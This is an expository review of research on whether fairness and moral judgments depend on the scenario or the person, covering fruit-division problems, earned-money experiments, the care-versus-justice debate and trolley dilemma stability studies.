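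A lower figure for Smith had a different effect in the taste story. When the most he would pay fell from $0.50 to $0.20 a pound, support for the utilitarian division rose from 35% to 47%. The maximin division, which now gives Jones only four grapefruit, got 6%. Another 28% still gave Jones eight, the same share as before, although this no longer makes the men equal. Some of the people who chose eight in the original taste story may simply have wanted Jones to have most of the grapefruit, so the 28% in the table probably overstates the appeal of maximin. If the groups were alike and sampling error is ignored, at least 54% of people would divide the fruit differently for need and for taste at Smith's higher figure, and at least 76% at his lower one.

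Another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems counts against concluding that people use maximin for needs and something closer to utilitarianism for tastes. In this problem, each grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and each avocado 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G for every milligram of F. Smith needs only G. Jones and Smith can get exactly the same benefits as in the original need problem, including 800 milligrams each, or 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. But only 37% of the 110 respondents chose 800 each, and 38% chose the utilitarian division of 1,200 and 600, which 2% had chosen in the original problem.

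Both problems are about need, yet support for maximin fell almost as much between them as it did between need and taste. This is probably because Smith has no use for the grapefruit in the new problem, so the men compete only for avocados. Splitting the avocados evenly and giving Jones the grapefruit happens to produce the utilitarian result, so many of the 38% may have been sharing equally rather than maximizing anything. "Need" seems too broad a category to predict which theory will fit.

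### One theory with changing weights

In *Fair and Square*, Konow (2001) suggests how a single theory might cover such cases. He argues that justice is context-dependent, meaning that general principles exist but people interpret them in the light of the context. Many earlier researchers had treated justice as context-specific, with no general principles. In a later review of the evidence, *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, Konow (2003) combines three principles: meeting basic needs, making the total benefit large, and rewarding people in proportion to what they are responsible for. The context determines how much weight each principle gets. On this account, need gets a large weight in the vitamin story, while the total benefit can count for more in the taste story because nobody's health is at stake.

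If those weights shift in the same direction for most people, Konow's theory is a version of scenario-dependence, even though he presents it as a single theory. The theory makes predictions only if someone specifies in advance which contexts favor which principle.

Konow's review shows how much the choice of problem matters. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups of five students agreed on a rule for distributing income before they knew which income class each of them would be in. The experiments attempted to recreate Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Only one of 81 groups chose maximin, and the vast majority chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Maximin, which 82% of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents followed for vitamins, was thus the least popular rule for incomes. However,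 the studies also differed in that the students had a personal stake and Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents didn't.

People's answers also vary from one taste problem to another. Konow asked 211 people how to share six pies between Ann and Betty, who enjoys pie twice as much as Ann. An equal split was chosen by 56%, while 40% gave Betty four pies and Ann two. Only 9% split the fruit equally in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's taste story, but that would have left Jones with six avocados he detests, whereas splitting the pies equally wastes nothing.

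Konow expects people's views of fairness to converge when they have nothing to gain, and he attributes most of the remaining differences to information, experience and interests. When he varied a scenario, each respondent saw at most one version, so his surveys can't test this for individuals. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's data have the same limitation, since they would look no different if some respondents applied one theory to every story.

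### Dividing earned money

Jones and Smith did nothing to earn the fruit, but when people divide money they have produced, they can also disagree about who deserves it. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, studied this disagreement with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school.

Each student received 300 kroner, about $50, and a randomly assigned rate of return that either doubled or quadrupled any money invested. Students chose how much to invest in two games, each with a different partner, and then proposed how to divide what the pair had produced. One proposal from one game, either the student's own or the partner's, determined each student's payment.

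Suppose a woman invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while her partner invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. A strict egalitarian would give her half of the 1,000 kroner, or 500. A libertarian would give her the 800 she produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. The woman chose to invest 200 of the 300 kroner invested, but her rate of return was luck, so she should get two-thirds of the total, about 667. The libertarian divides the total in proportion to what each person produced, and the liberal egalitarian divides it in proportion to what each person invested. Bar-Hillel and Yaari took up proportionality rules of this kind in a follow-up, *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (1992).

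Self-interest complicates the inference. If the woman keeps 800, she could be a libertarian who follows her ideal, a liberal egalitarian who takes 133 more than she thinks fair, or a strict egalitarian who takes 300 more. Cappelen and colleagues model the amount a person would most like to keep as

y = m + (γ/β) × X,

where m is the amount her ideal gives her, X is the total, γ is the weight she puts on money, and β is the weight she puts on fairness. The formula applies as long as it gives no more than X, and someone with a β of zero keeps everything. The second game helps to separate ideals from greed. If the woman is an egalitarian who takes 300 kroner extra out of 1,000, she should do the same with a partner who produced more than she did. If she is a libertarian, she should then keep much less.

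75 of the 96 students offered their partners less than any of the three ideals required, so Cappelen and colleagues didn't try to classify individuals. They estimated how common each ideal was in the whole group: 43.5% strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors on the two larger shares were about nine points, so it is unclear which of those ideals is more common. Removing any one of the three ideals made the model's fit clearly worse.

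These percentages don't establish that the framework depends on the person, because the model assumes that each student has one ideal and applies it in both games. If students had switched ideals between games, the model would still have produced three percentages that looked like shares of people. The study also covers only the division of investment proceeds, though the partners' investments and rates of return varied, so we can't tell from it whether someone who is libertarian about dividing those proceeds would also be libertarian about dividing vitamins.

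Cappelen and colleagues tested one kind of switching, which they call "moral wriggling," in which people choose whichever ideal pays best in the situation at hand. If everyone did this, the average share that students could justify keeping would rise from 50% to 59.3% in the situations where the ideals could disagree. Students claimed 73% in those situations and 71% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against everyone wriggling, but many students might still have done so. If half of them had, the expected rise would have been about five points, which could easily have gone undetected in 190 proposals because offers varied so widely (a standard deviation of 22 points).

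### Following the same people

*The Consistency of Fairness Rules* (Ubeda, 2010) tested directly whether people switch between fairness rules. Sixty Oxford students each divided tokens in 20 rounds, with a partner drawn at random each round. They earned the tokens by unscrambling words, and then random shocks halved some people's earnings. A liberal egalitarian would divide the tokens according to how many words each person had solved, and a libertarian according to how many tokens each had left after the shocks. Students learned nothing about their partners' decisions until the end, when the computer selected one round for payment.

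The group's choices looked stable. Strict egalitarian divisions made up 22% of choices in the opening round and 19% over all 20 rounds. The corresponding shares were 8% and 9% for liberal egalitarian divisions and 12% and 9% for libertarian ones. Individual students' choices were much less stable. Seven students split the tokens equally at least 17 times, and 21 kept everything that often, but nobody followed the liberal egalitarian or the libertarian rule as consistently.

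Ubeda counted only exact matches, which favors rules that are easy to calculate. Half of 58 tokens is easier to work out than a share in proportion to words solved. Still, occasional mistakes are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. A libertarian who found the exact amount 80% of the time would have about a 97% chance of matching the rule in at least 13 of 20 rounds. But apart from the seven equal splitters, no student matched any of the three fairness rules in more than 12 rounds.

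Students tended to switch to the rule that benefited them most. When a student's division matched one of the three rules, that rule was the most profitable of the three for the student 77% of the time. One student reported having done "all three depending on the situation". These students apparently wanted to be fair, but their idea of fairness depended on what they stood to gain.

This is strong evidence that people dividing their own money lack stable ideals, but much weaker evidence about lay moral judgment in general. A student who favors equal shares after solving three words and proportional shares after solving nine may be justifying whichever rule gives her more money. She might apply one rule every time if she were dividing tokens between two strangers. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents had nothing to gain from Jones or Smith, so self-interest can't explain why their answers changed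 with the story.

A person who divides money differently from one task to the next doesn't always have unstable preferences. Someone who gives more when giving costs less may have the same preferences throughout. Blanco and colleagues (2011) observe that tests of models of concern for others usually compare different samples in different experiments. They describe an exception in which James Andreoni and John Miller gave the same people several division tasks and varied the cost of giving money away. Most people's choices satisfied the axioms of revealed preference, which means, roughly, that one fixed ranking of outcomes could explain them.

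The timing of a decision can also produce apparent reversals. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues compared people's choices before and after chance had settled an outcome. The most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair in advance, then switch to the one that was fair in its results. When people could plan ahead or commit themselves, their choices suggested that the most common attitude was a stable preference for applying simple rules, which gave different answers at the two times, though a consequentialist might call the switch inconsistent. The group was mixed, but an unchanging deontological framework would explain the reversal for many of these people.

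### A problem that combines the two designs

Testing whether people keep the same ideal across types of problem requires a crossed design in which every theory implies a division in each story. The existing problems don't allow this, because a libertarian has no basis for dividing fruit that nobody produced, and Cappelen and colleagues' model includes neither maximin nor utilitarianism.

A new problem could include both need and work, so that each theory of fairness gives a different answer. Suppose Jones and Smith have picked 12 grapefruit together. Jones worked seven hours and Smith five, but Jones had better trees and picked nine of the 12. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit, and Smith's gets 50. A strict egalitarian gives Jones six grapefruit, a liberal egalitarian seven, a libertarian nine, a maximin theorist four and a utilitarian all 12. The researcher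 can then keep the numbers and replace the vitamins with how much each man enjoys grapefruit, or with what he believes they contain.

If most people answer "four" for vitamins and "nine" for enjoyment, the story determines which theory they use. If one person answers "nine" in every story while another always answers "six", each has a stable ideal. The researcher needs several problems in each story, because a person who answers "six" to a single problem may only be looking for a compromise between four and nine. The problems should have different hours, harvests and rates of absorption, so that a compromise and a theory don't always give the same number. People should also answer some problems again on a later day, to show how much of the switching is noise.

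Respondents should divide other people's goods. Cappelen and colleagues object that people with no stake never have to show that they would act on their ideals, and that their answers can be very sensitive to framing. Paying the recipients real money would partly answer this objection without giving respondents a stake in which rule they choose. A second set of problems, in which the respondent is Jones or Smith, could then show how much switching begins only when the respondent has something to gain.

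## Care and justice: the reasoner's gender or the dilemma?

The psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan disagreed about how women reason about morality, but both expected each person to reason in the same way from problem to problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, other researchers tested whether moral reasoning depended more on the person or on the dilemma.

Kohlberg believed that moral reasoning develops in stages. At Stage 3, people care about loyalty, trust and living up to what others expect of a good spouse or friend. At Stage 4, they think about their duties to society and upholding its order. He expected universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it, to come late in the sequence. He saw a stage as a structure of thought rather than an opinion on some topic, so a person who had reached Stage 4 should reason that way about most dilemmas.

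In 1982, Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scoring favored justice. She argued that women tend to reason about relationships and responsibility for others, which Kohlberg's system places at Stage 3, while men tend to reason about rights and fairness, which it places at Stage 4. She described the difference as related to sex but not specific to either sex.

The complaint about stages has found little support. Wark (1992), in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-Role, and Type of Moral Dilemma*, cites a 1984 review by Lawrence Walker in which most studies found no sex difference in stage, and the differences found in the others disappeared after controlling for factors such as education. But women and men could still differ in orientation, meaning their preference for care or justice, even if they reach the same stages.

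### Scoring the reasons

In the Heinz dilemma, Kohlberg's best-known problem, a druggist charges $4,000 for a drug that might save Heinz's dying wife, and Heinz can raise only half of that. Interviewers ask whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why.

Wark measured orientation by splitting each person's answers into separate judgments, about seven per dilemma, and giving each judgment a percentage for care. A judgment based mainly on care scores 100, one based mainly on justice scores 0, and an even mixture scores 50. Judgments that lean one way but contain an element of the other score 75 or 25. The person's care score for a dilemma is the average of these percentages.

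Two brothers might agree that Heinz should steal the drug but give different reasons. One brother's judgment would score 100 if he says that Heinz's wife depends on him and he can't stand by while she suffers, and the other's would score 0 if he says that her right to live outweighs the druggist's right to his property. People who say Heinz shouldn't steal it can also give either kind of reason: his wife would be left alone if he went to prison, or the drug belongs to the druggist.

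Care and justice are therefore styles of justification, and a care score doesn't show which framework best predicts someone's verdicts. A consequentialist who wants to prevent the wife's suffering and a deontologist who insists on a husband's special duty to her could both be counted as giving care reasons. *Moral decision-making in real life* describes this kind of research as concerned with how adequately people justify their solutions. Someone's care score may change from one dilemma to another even if the framework that best predicts her verdicts stays the same.

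### Problems that people choose for themselves

Gilligan based her theory on what women said about real-life dilemmas. These matter more to people than the Heinz dilemma does, but when people choose their own dilemmas, they differ in both what they reason about and how they reason.

Suppose that men and women both give care reasons 80% of the time when discussing trouble between friends and 20% of the time when discussing rules at work. If 70% of women and 30% of men choose to talk about friends, and the rest talk about work, women will give care reasons 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62% of the time, and men 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the choice of problem, so it disappears if a researcher gives everyone the same one. In a real study, a gap that remained would mean that men and women reason differently about that problem.

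Walker, de Vries and Trevethan (1987) found signs of this confound. According to Wark's summary, women gave more care-based judgments than men on only two of Kohlberg's nine dilemmas. On real-life dilemmas, only the parents in middle adulthood showed a gender difference, and it disappeared when the researchers compared dilemmas with similar content.

Wark's own study used both shared and self-chosen problems. The participants, 55 men and 55 women who were all undergraduates at Simon Fraser University in Canada, wrote about Heinz and about a sequel in which a police officer must decide whether to report him. They also described two moral conflicts from memory, a "personal" one involving someone they had a significant relationship with and an "impersonal" one that didn't involve such a person. In the table, "mostly care" means a care score above 60%, and "mostly justice" means one below 40%.

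| Dilemma | Respondents | Mostly care | Mixed | Mostly justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and the officer | Men | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| Heinz and the officer | Women | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Impersonal, self-chosen | Men | 22% | 8% | 71% |
| Impersonal, self-chosen | Women | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Personal, self-chosen | Men | 28% | 26% | 45% |
| Personal, self-chosen | Women | 68% | 14% | 18% |

Men and women scored almost the same on the problem they had in common. On the personal problems they had chosen, women's care scores averaged 69% and men's 39%.

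Wark then sorted the personal conflicts by content. Women more often described conflicts about care, such as whether to tell a friend that she is in a bad relationship, while men more often described conflicts between care and justice, such as whether to report a friend who cheated on an exam. Men's and women's care scores did not differ significantly within either kind of conflict.

Students' stage of reasoning also varied with the dilemma. It was highest for the Heinz dilemma, lower for impersonal conflicts, and lowest for personal ones. Kohlberg could accept this, since he thought his dilemmas brought out people's best reasoning. He would have more trouble explaining why students' stage scores for Heinz barely correlated with their scores for the impersonal conflict (0.09) or the personal one (0.03). The scores covered a narrow range, though, which lowers correlations.

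The real-life conflicts that drew the highest-stage reasoning were mostly about public questions such as war and capital punishment, while those that drew the lowest were mostly about matters such as cheating on exams or parents' expectations. Kohlberg's successors Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) later limited his theory in a similar way. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, they consider theories like his most useful for questions about the structure of society, which they distinguish from face-to-face relations in everyday life.

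Wark and Krebs (1996) appear to report the same experiment as the thesis, with the same tests and the same numbers of men and women. They too found that women made more care-based judgments about personal dilemmas. But they also found that women reasoned about these dilemmas at a higher stage than men, whereas the thesis found no gender difference in stage. Either result counts against Gilligan's claim that Kohlberg's scoring is biased against women.

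### Whether the choice of problem is part of the orientation

Defenders of stable orientations can reply that the problems people choose to describe reveal how they think. If a woman sees morality as looking after people, a friend's bad relationship may come to mind when a researcher asks her to describe a moral conflict. A man may have a friend in the same trouble and never think of it as a moral matter. Giving both the same dilemma would then remove the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

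This reply also raises a problem for Wark's comparison within each kind of conflict. Wark treats the sorting of conflicts as independent of the care scores, but both relied on the students' own accounts and used similar criteria. One person might describe a quarrel as a betrayal of trust, and another might describe the same quarrel as a broken agreement. Scorers could then put the two accounts in different categories, and a comparison within categories would miss the difference in how the two people saw it.

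Wark's second study avoids this problem because 30 men and 30 women read the same descriptions of everyday conflicts. In one, someone close to you wants you to act against your beliefs, for example by using drugs or stealing. Twenty-two of the men and 20 of the women listed issues of both care and justice. Across the conflicts, men and women did not differ in how much they thought care and justice were involved.

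Men and women also did not differ in how far they considered the conflicts a moral concern, which is evidence against the defenders' reply. The second study doesn't support the idea that women simply meet different problems either, since both reported similar experience of these conflicts. They were also equally willing to discuss them. The only difference that might help to explain the women's choices in the first study was that women rated one of the care conflicts as more significant than men did.

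In *Gender Differences in Moral Reasoning*, Clopton and Sorell (1993) limited the problems to parenting, supplying some dilemmas and asking participants for others. Women and men did not differ in their use of care or justice, and Clopton and Sorell concluded that the differences found elsewhere come from people's current situations in life rather than from stable characteristics of gender. This answers the defenders better than the Heinz results do, because participants could still describe some problems in their own way. However, parenting problems may lead nearly everyone to give care reasons, as the Heinz dilemma led most of Wark's students to give justice reasons, which would make a gender difference hard to detect.

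The gender difference sometimes remains even when men and women consider the same dilemmas. In *The Construction of Moral Dilemmas in Everyday Life*, 30 women and 30 men listed the issues they saw in the same set of dilemma descriptions, and women rated dilemmas about social pressure as involving more care issues than men did. Still, the study concluded that Gilligan's model underestimates the influence of the dilemma's content. A more direct way to test the defenders' reply would be to have people on both sides of a real quarrel describe it separately, so that each could frame the problem in their own way while still describing the same quarrel.

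### Gender and other differences between people

In a meta-analysis, *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, Jaffee and Hyde (2000) found that women used care reasoning more than men did (d = 0.28) and men used justice reasoning more than women did (d = 0.19). Here d is the difference between women's and men's averages divided by the standard deviation within each sex. In *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, Hyde (2005) gives the number of reports as 160 for care and 95 for justice, and classes both differences as small.

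If care scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both sexes, a d of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen woman will score higher than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. Gender would then account for only about 2% of the variance in scores.

An average across studies can also hide differences between dilemmas as large as the one Wark found between the Heinz dilemma and the personal problems. The study characteristics that Jaffee and Hyde examined accounted for 16% of the variance in the gender gap for care and 17% for justice. Some of the remaining variance must be chance, but some may have causes they didn't measure.

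Orientation could depend on the person even without a gender gap. If half of all women and half of all men always reasoned from care, and everyone else always reasoned from justice, we could predict someone's reasons from how they had reasoned before, but not from their gender.

Wark's students were somewhat consistent, but only between the two problems they had chosen. Their care scores for Heinz correlated at only 0.07 with their scores for the impersonal conflict and 0.08 with those for the personal one. These low correlations are weak evidence about individuals, because most people reasoned from justice about Heinz. Scores for the two self-chosen conflicts correlated at 0.43, or about 0.55 after correcting for disagreement between scorers. Some of that correlation could come from students picking similar problems both times.

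Leman and Haviv (2002), in *Moral decision-making in real life*, asked 58 students to discuss two personal and two impersonal real-life dilemmas, and found that orientation was not consistent across them. They also found an interaction between dilemma type and gender role, meaning how far people have traits traditionally considered masculine or feminine. Wark had found no effect of gender role on orientation.

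*The Construction of Moral Dilemmas in Everyday Life*, in which everyone read the same descriptions, also found little consistency within individuals. *Real-Life Moral Judgment* (1996), a dissertation that used a similar task, reports that the issues people saw depended on both the dilemma and the person, but that the differences between people were unrelated to gender. In each of Wark's second study, the dissertation and the later article, 30 men and 30 women listed the issues in real-life dilemmas, so the three may describe some of the same participants and shouldn't count as independent results.

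Wark's participants considered each dilemma only once, so differences between people that don't carry over to other dilemmas could be either a person-by-scenario interaction or noise.

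## Sacrificing one person to save several

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can kill one person to save several. Researchers have often changed a single feature of such a case, and a few have given the same people the same cases on different days. Their work offers evidence on whether moral judgments depend on the scenario, the person, or both.

The best-known pair of cases is the switch and the footbridge. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) cites an online survey across 42 countries in which 81% of people would divert the trolley but only 51% would push the man. If the same people answered both cases, at least 30% gave different answers to the two.

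Pushing the man requires physical contact and uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect. Both features of pushing lowered approval in all 42 countries. People also tend to think it worse to kill by acting than to let someone die, but both cases require an action, so this tendency can't explain the gap in approval.

The survey reached only people who had internet access and could read a national language. Winking and Koster put similar cases to villagers in an indigenous community in Nicaragua, who accepted the sacrifice more often than people in earlier studies and did not judge acting more harshly than letting people die. In another study, the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice the one man, largely because they feared that his relatives would take revenge. People who refuse for this reason are judging by consequences, even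 though they give the same answer as a deontologist.

### Feeling and calculation

The psychologist Joshua Greene uses a dual-process theory to explain why people judge the two cases differently. The theory links each framework to a different mental process. Imagining an up-close harm, such as pushing someone, triggers a quick negative emotion that leads people to reject the act, while slower reasoning about outcomes leads them to accept it. Diverting a trolley provokes little emotion, so people usually judge that case by reasoning, but in the footbridge case they have to override the emotion to approve of pushing. If Greene is right, the framework depends on the scenario because the scenario determines which process has more influence on the judgment.

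*Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) summarizes the early evidence. Greene and his colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, and more in areas associated with working memory when they considered "impersonal" ones like the switch. They also reported that people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one, as though approving required overcoming an aversion.

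In 2009, McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the original response times and traced the result to a few of the scenarios. For example, suppose people take six seconds to answer a real dilemma, whether or not they approve of the act, but two seconds to reject a pointless killing. If a study uses 15 real dilemmas, in which people approve of the act half the time, and five pointless killings, which everyone rejects, approvals will average six seconds and rejections 4.4, even though nobody takes longer to approve of an act than to reject it.

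The reanalysis removes one piece of evidence for the theory, but there are others. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes an experiment in which a distracting mental task weakened people's tendency to choose the best outcome but not their tendency to reject harm. It also reviews findings that emotion seems to affect utilitarian judgments too, and that deliberation seems to affect deontological ones, which have led some researchers to soften the theory. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. That would be surprising if deontological judgments came only from automatic reactions.

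Even if each framework did have its own process, people could differ in how strong each process is. Bartels found that the situation and the person both mattered, and that they interacted. He asked people to judge policies that harm some resource to prevent greater harm to it. In an example from earlier research, opening a dam kills two species of fish downstream but saves 20 upstream. When people judged a harmful policy by itself, their approval depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules and how much they relied on intuition. When they compared it with letting the greater harm happen, their approval depended on the total harm and no longer on whether the policy caused the harm or allowed it.

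This is a problem for the view that the type of problem determines the framework. The fish and the dam are the same in both versions, yet people gave weight to different considerations when they could see the alternative. A defender of the view could count judging one option and comparing two as different types of problem, but would have to make that distinction before seeing the results.

### The same people on another day

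Large effects of context have led some psychologists to doubt that people have lasting moral principles. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested this by checking whether people keep their position relative to others in how often they give utilitarian answers. In their first study, 122 adults answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas, and again at least eight days later. People's average answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, each person made 32 judgments across eight contexts that earlier research had found to change how often people give utilitarian answers. People largely kept their relative position from one context to the next.

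People can differ consistently in their moral judgments even when the scenario has a large effect. Suppose three people rate pushing the man at 1, 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and diverting the trolley at 3, 4 and 6. Each person's rating is two points higher for diverting the trolley, yet the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly.

Helzer and colleagues report near-perfect consistency when they combined people's decisions, but combining decisions itself makes people look more consistent. If any two single judgments correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k such judgments correlate at

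kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With r = 0.3 and 16 judgments in each set, the averages correlate at 4.8/5.5, or about 0.87. A person's overall willingness to accept sacrifices can therefore be very stable even if it has only a modest influence on any one verdict and her answer to the switch case poorly predicts her answer to the footbridge case.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should cause one death to save five in each of six dilemmas. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then answered the same dilemmas six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. For individual dilemmas, the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.66.

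Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat this as a replication of Helzer and colleagues' 0.66, but one figure is the consistency of an average over five yes-or-no answers, and the other is the typical consistency of a single rating on a longer scale. The second is easier to interpret. Everyone rating a given dilemma faces the same scenario, so ratings differ only because of people's leniency, their particular responses to that dilemma, and noise. A retest correlation of 0.66 means that roughly two-thirds of the variance among people is stable and one-third is noise, provided that people weren't just repeating remembered answers. It can't show how much of the stable part is general leniency rather than a response to that one dilemma.

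People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, reversing the verdict on whether the agent should act. The average crossing covered 3.56 points, so these were not just small shifts around the middle of the scale. If everyone were equally consistent, a 14% reversal rate would mean that people gave their usual answer about 92% of the time, and no forecast of these verdicts could be right more often than that.

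The dilemma in which a surgeon can kill a patient for his organs shows why correlations alone can mislead. Its correlation was below average, at 0.61, but it also had the fewest crossings, at 8%. The footbridge dilemma had a higher correlation, 0.72, but slightly more crossings, at 10%. The surgeon dilemma's correlation is probably low because most people firmly reject the operation, so their answers differ little.

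Just over half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, and most of those did so on only one or two. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, a researcher who classifies people as utilitarians or deontologists from a single dilemma will classify about one in seven differently a week later. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas with the items on two moral questionnaires and found similar stability.

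Changes of verdict would be less troubling if people had reconsidered and found better reasons. To check this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested 241 of the participants a third time. People who have been persuaded should keep their new view, but the odds of crossing the midpoint in the third round were about five times as high for people who had crossed it between the first two rounds as for those who had not. Scores on questionnaires and puzzles that measure how reflective people are predicted little or nothing about who changed. About 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for only 19% of the crossings between the first two rounds.

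None of these tests is decisive alone. People can forget what persuaded them, and someone who sees strong reasons on both sides may change their mind repeatedly because of them. Still, if good arguments had caused most of the changes, at least one of the three tests should have shown clearer signs of it.

### What the stable trait is

Some people are consistently more willing than others to sacrifice one person for several. Helzer and colleagues call this difference utilitarianism, but someone willing to make the sacrifice may just have a weak aversion to violence, or be lenient about wrongdoing in general. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, explore leniency as a partial explanation for the link between thinking style and "utilitarian" answers. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Morals*, found that antisocial personality traits predict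 such answers, which is odd if the answers express concern for everyone's welfare.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate two parts of utilitarian thinking. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. "Impartial beneficence" is equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers, even when it requires a large personal sacrifice. A utilitarian has to accept both, because both follow from the aim of maximizing total welfare. The two were closely associated among moral philosophers but independent in the general population. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with mild psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm.

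Answers to trolley problems mainly reflect attitudes to instrumental harm. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2020), Caviola, Kahane and colleagues gave 400 Americans variants of the switch and footbridge cases. Approval of the sacrifice correlated at 0.45 with the instrumental harm part of the scale and at 0.16 with the impartial beneficence part. The two parts correlated at only 0.15 with each other.

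A framework can fit a person's judgments whatever his motives, so consequentialism could perfectly predict a callous man's verdicts on sacrifices. But if the framework depends on the person, he must also use the same one for other types of problem. On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, accepting harm for the greater good barely predicts whether someone thinks he should give much of his income to strangers. These results count against the idea that most people consistently apply or reject utilitarianism across different types of problem. They are not a full test, because the scale measures agreement with general statements, and people who agree with a principle often reject what it implies in a particular case.

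People also don't divide neatly into those who follow moral rules and those who count lives. In *Sensitivity to Moral Principles Predicts Both Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, Bostyn, Roets and Conway asked each participant to judge eight trolley problems that combined three distinctions: whether the sacrifice requires an action or only a failure to act, whether the death is a means or a side effect, and whether it involves physical contact. They measured a person's sensitivity to each principle by how much the person's ratings changed with the corresponding distinction. Sensitivity predicted both deontological and utilitarian tendencies, though one might expect sensitive people to score high on deontology and low on utilitarianism, since a consequentialist would ignore all three distinctions.

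In four of their studies, Bostyn and colleagues also gave a total of 1,076 participants dilemmas scored by process dissociation, which compares responses to harms that do more good than bad with responses to harms that don't. People sensitive to any of the three principles scored slightly higher on both deontology and utilitarianism. An ordinary trolley score treats the two as opposites, so the effects nearly canceled out on that measure. Bostyn and colleagues infer that people who notice moral distinctions engage deeply with a dilemma and try to balance the harm against the lives saved.

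Inattention could produce part of this pattern. A participant who clicks at random will show little sensitivity to any distinction, including the one between useful and useless harms, and so will get a utilitarian score near zero. Three of the four studies excluded nobody for inattention. The fourth removed people who failed an attention check and found the same pattern, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of it. The correlations were small, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, and too weak to predict much about a particular person.

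Process dissociation can also mistake a dislike of intervening for deontology, because the deontological answer in nearly all sacrificial dilemmas is to do nothing. Gawronski and Ng's *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). The model uses plausible dilemmas based on real events. In some, a norm forbids the act, as in trolley problems, while in others a norm requires it, such as a duty to rescue someone even though others would be worse off.

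The model assumes that a person chooses the option with the better outcome with probability C. Otherwise she follows the norm with probability N, and if neither the outcome nor the norm determines her choice, she does nothing with probability I. Suppose a woman and a man act in the following percentages of cases.

| What the norm says | Effect of acting | Woman acts | Man acts |
|---|---|---|---|
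| Forbids the act | More good than harm | 30% | 30% |
| Forbids the act | More harm than good | 10% | 10% |
| Requires the act | More good than harm | 70% | 30% |
| Requires the act | More harm than good | 50% | 10% |

Both act 20 percentage points more often when acting does more good than harm, so C is 0.2 for each of them. The woman also acts 40 points more often when a norm requires the act than when one forbids it. Her N is 0.4 divided by 1 − C, or 0.5. The man acts equally often whether a norm requires or forbids the act, so his N is zero. Their I values, 0.75 for the woman and about 0.88 for the man, account for how rarely they act when neither the consequences nor a norm favors it.

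Process dissociation can't distinguish between these two people. It uses only the first two rows of the table, where their answers are identical, so it gives both a utilitarian score of 0.2 and a deontological score of about 0.88. Yet norms matter to the woman and not to the man, who prefers not to act.

A person's trolley score could be stable because of her sensitivity to consequences, her sensitivity to moral norms, or her general preference for inaction. A longitudinal study using the CNI model, such as the one by Luke and Gawronski, can measure how stable each of these is. If her sensitivity to consequences and norms changed from one month to the next while her preference for inaction stayed the same, she would have a lasting reluctance to act rather than a lasting ethical framework.

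Bostyn and colleagues report an objection to the model's separation of moral norms from a preference for inaction. Baron and Goodwin argue that the difference between acting and not acting is part of deontology itself, because deontologists strictly forbid harming people but often regard helping them as praiseworthy rather than required. On that view, some of what the model counts as a preference for inaction should be counted under moral norms.

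### When the victims are animals

Variations on the trolley problem usually change what the agent does, but Caviola and colleagues kept the act the same and changed the victims. Their title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who considered, without fully endorsing, a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice some animals whenever doing so benefits animals more overall, but we may not do the same to people. If ordinary people agreed, they would apply one framework to animals and another to humans, which would be an unusually clear case of scenario-dependence.

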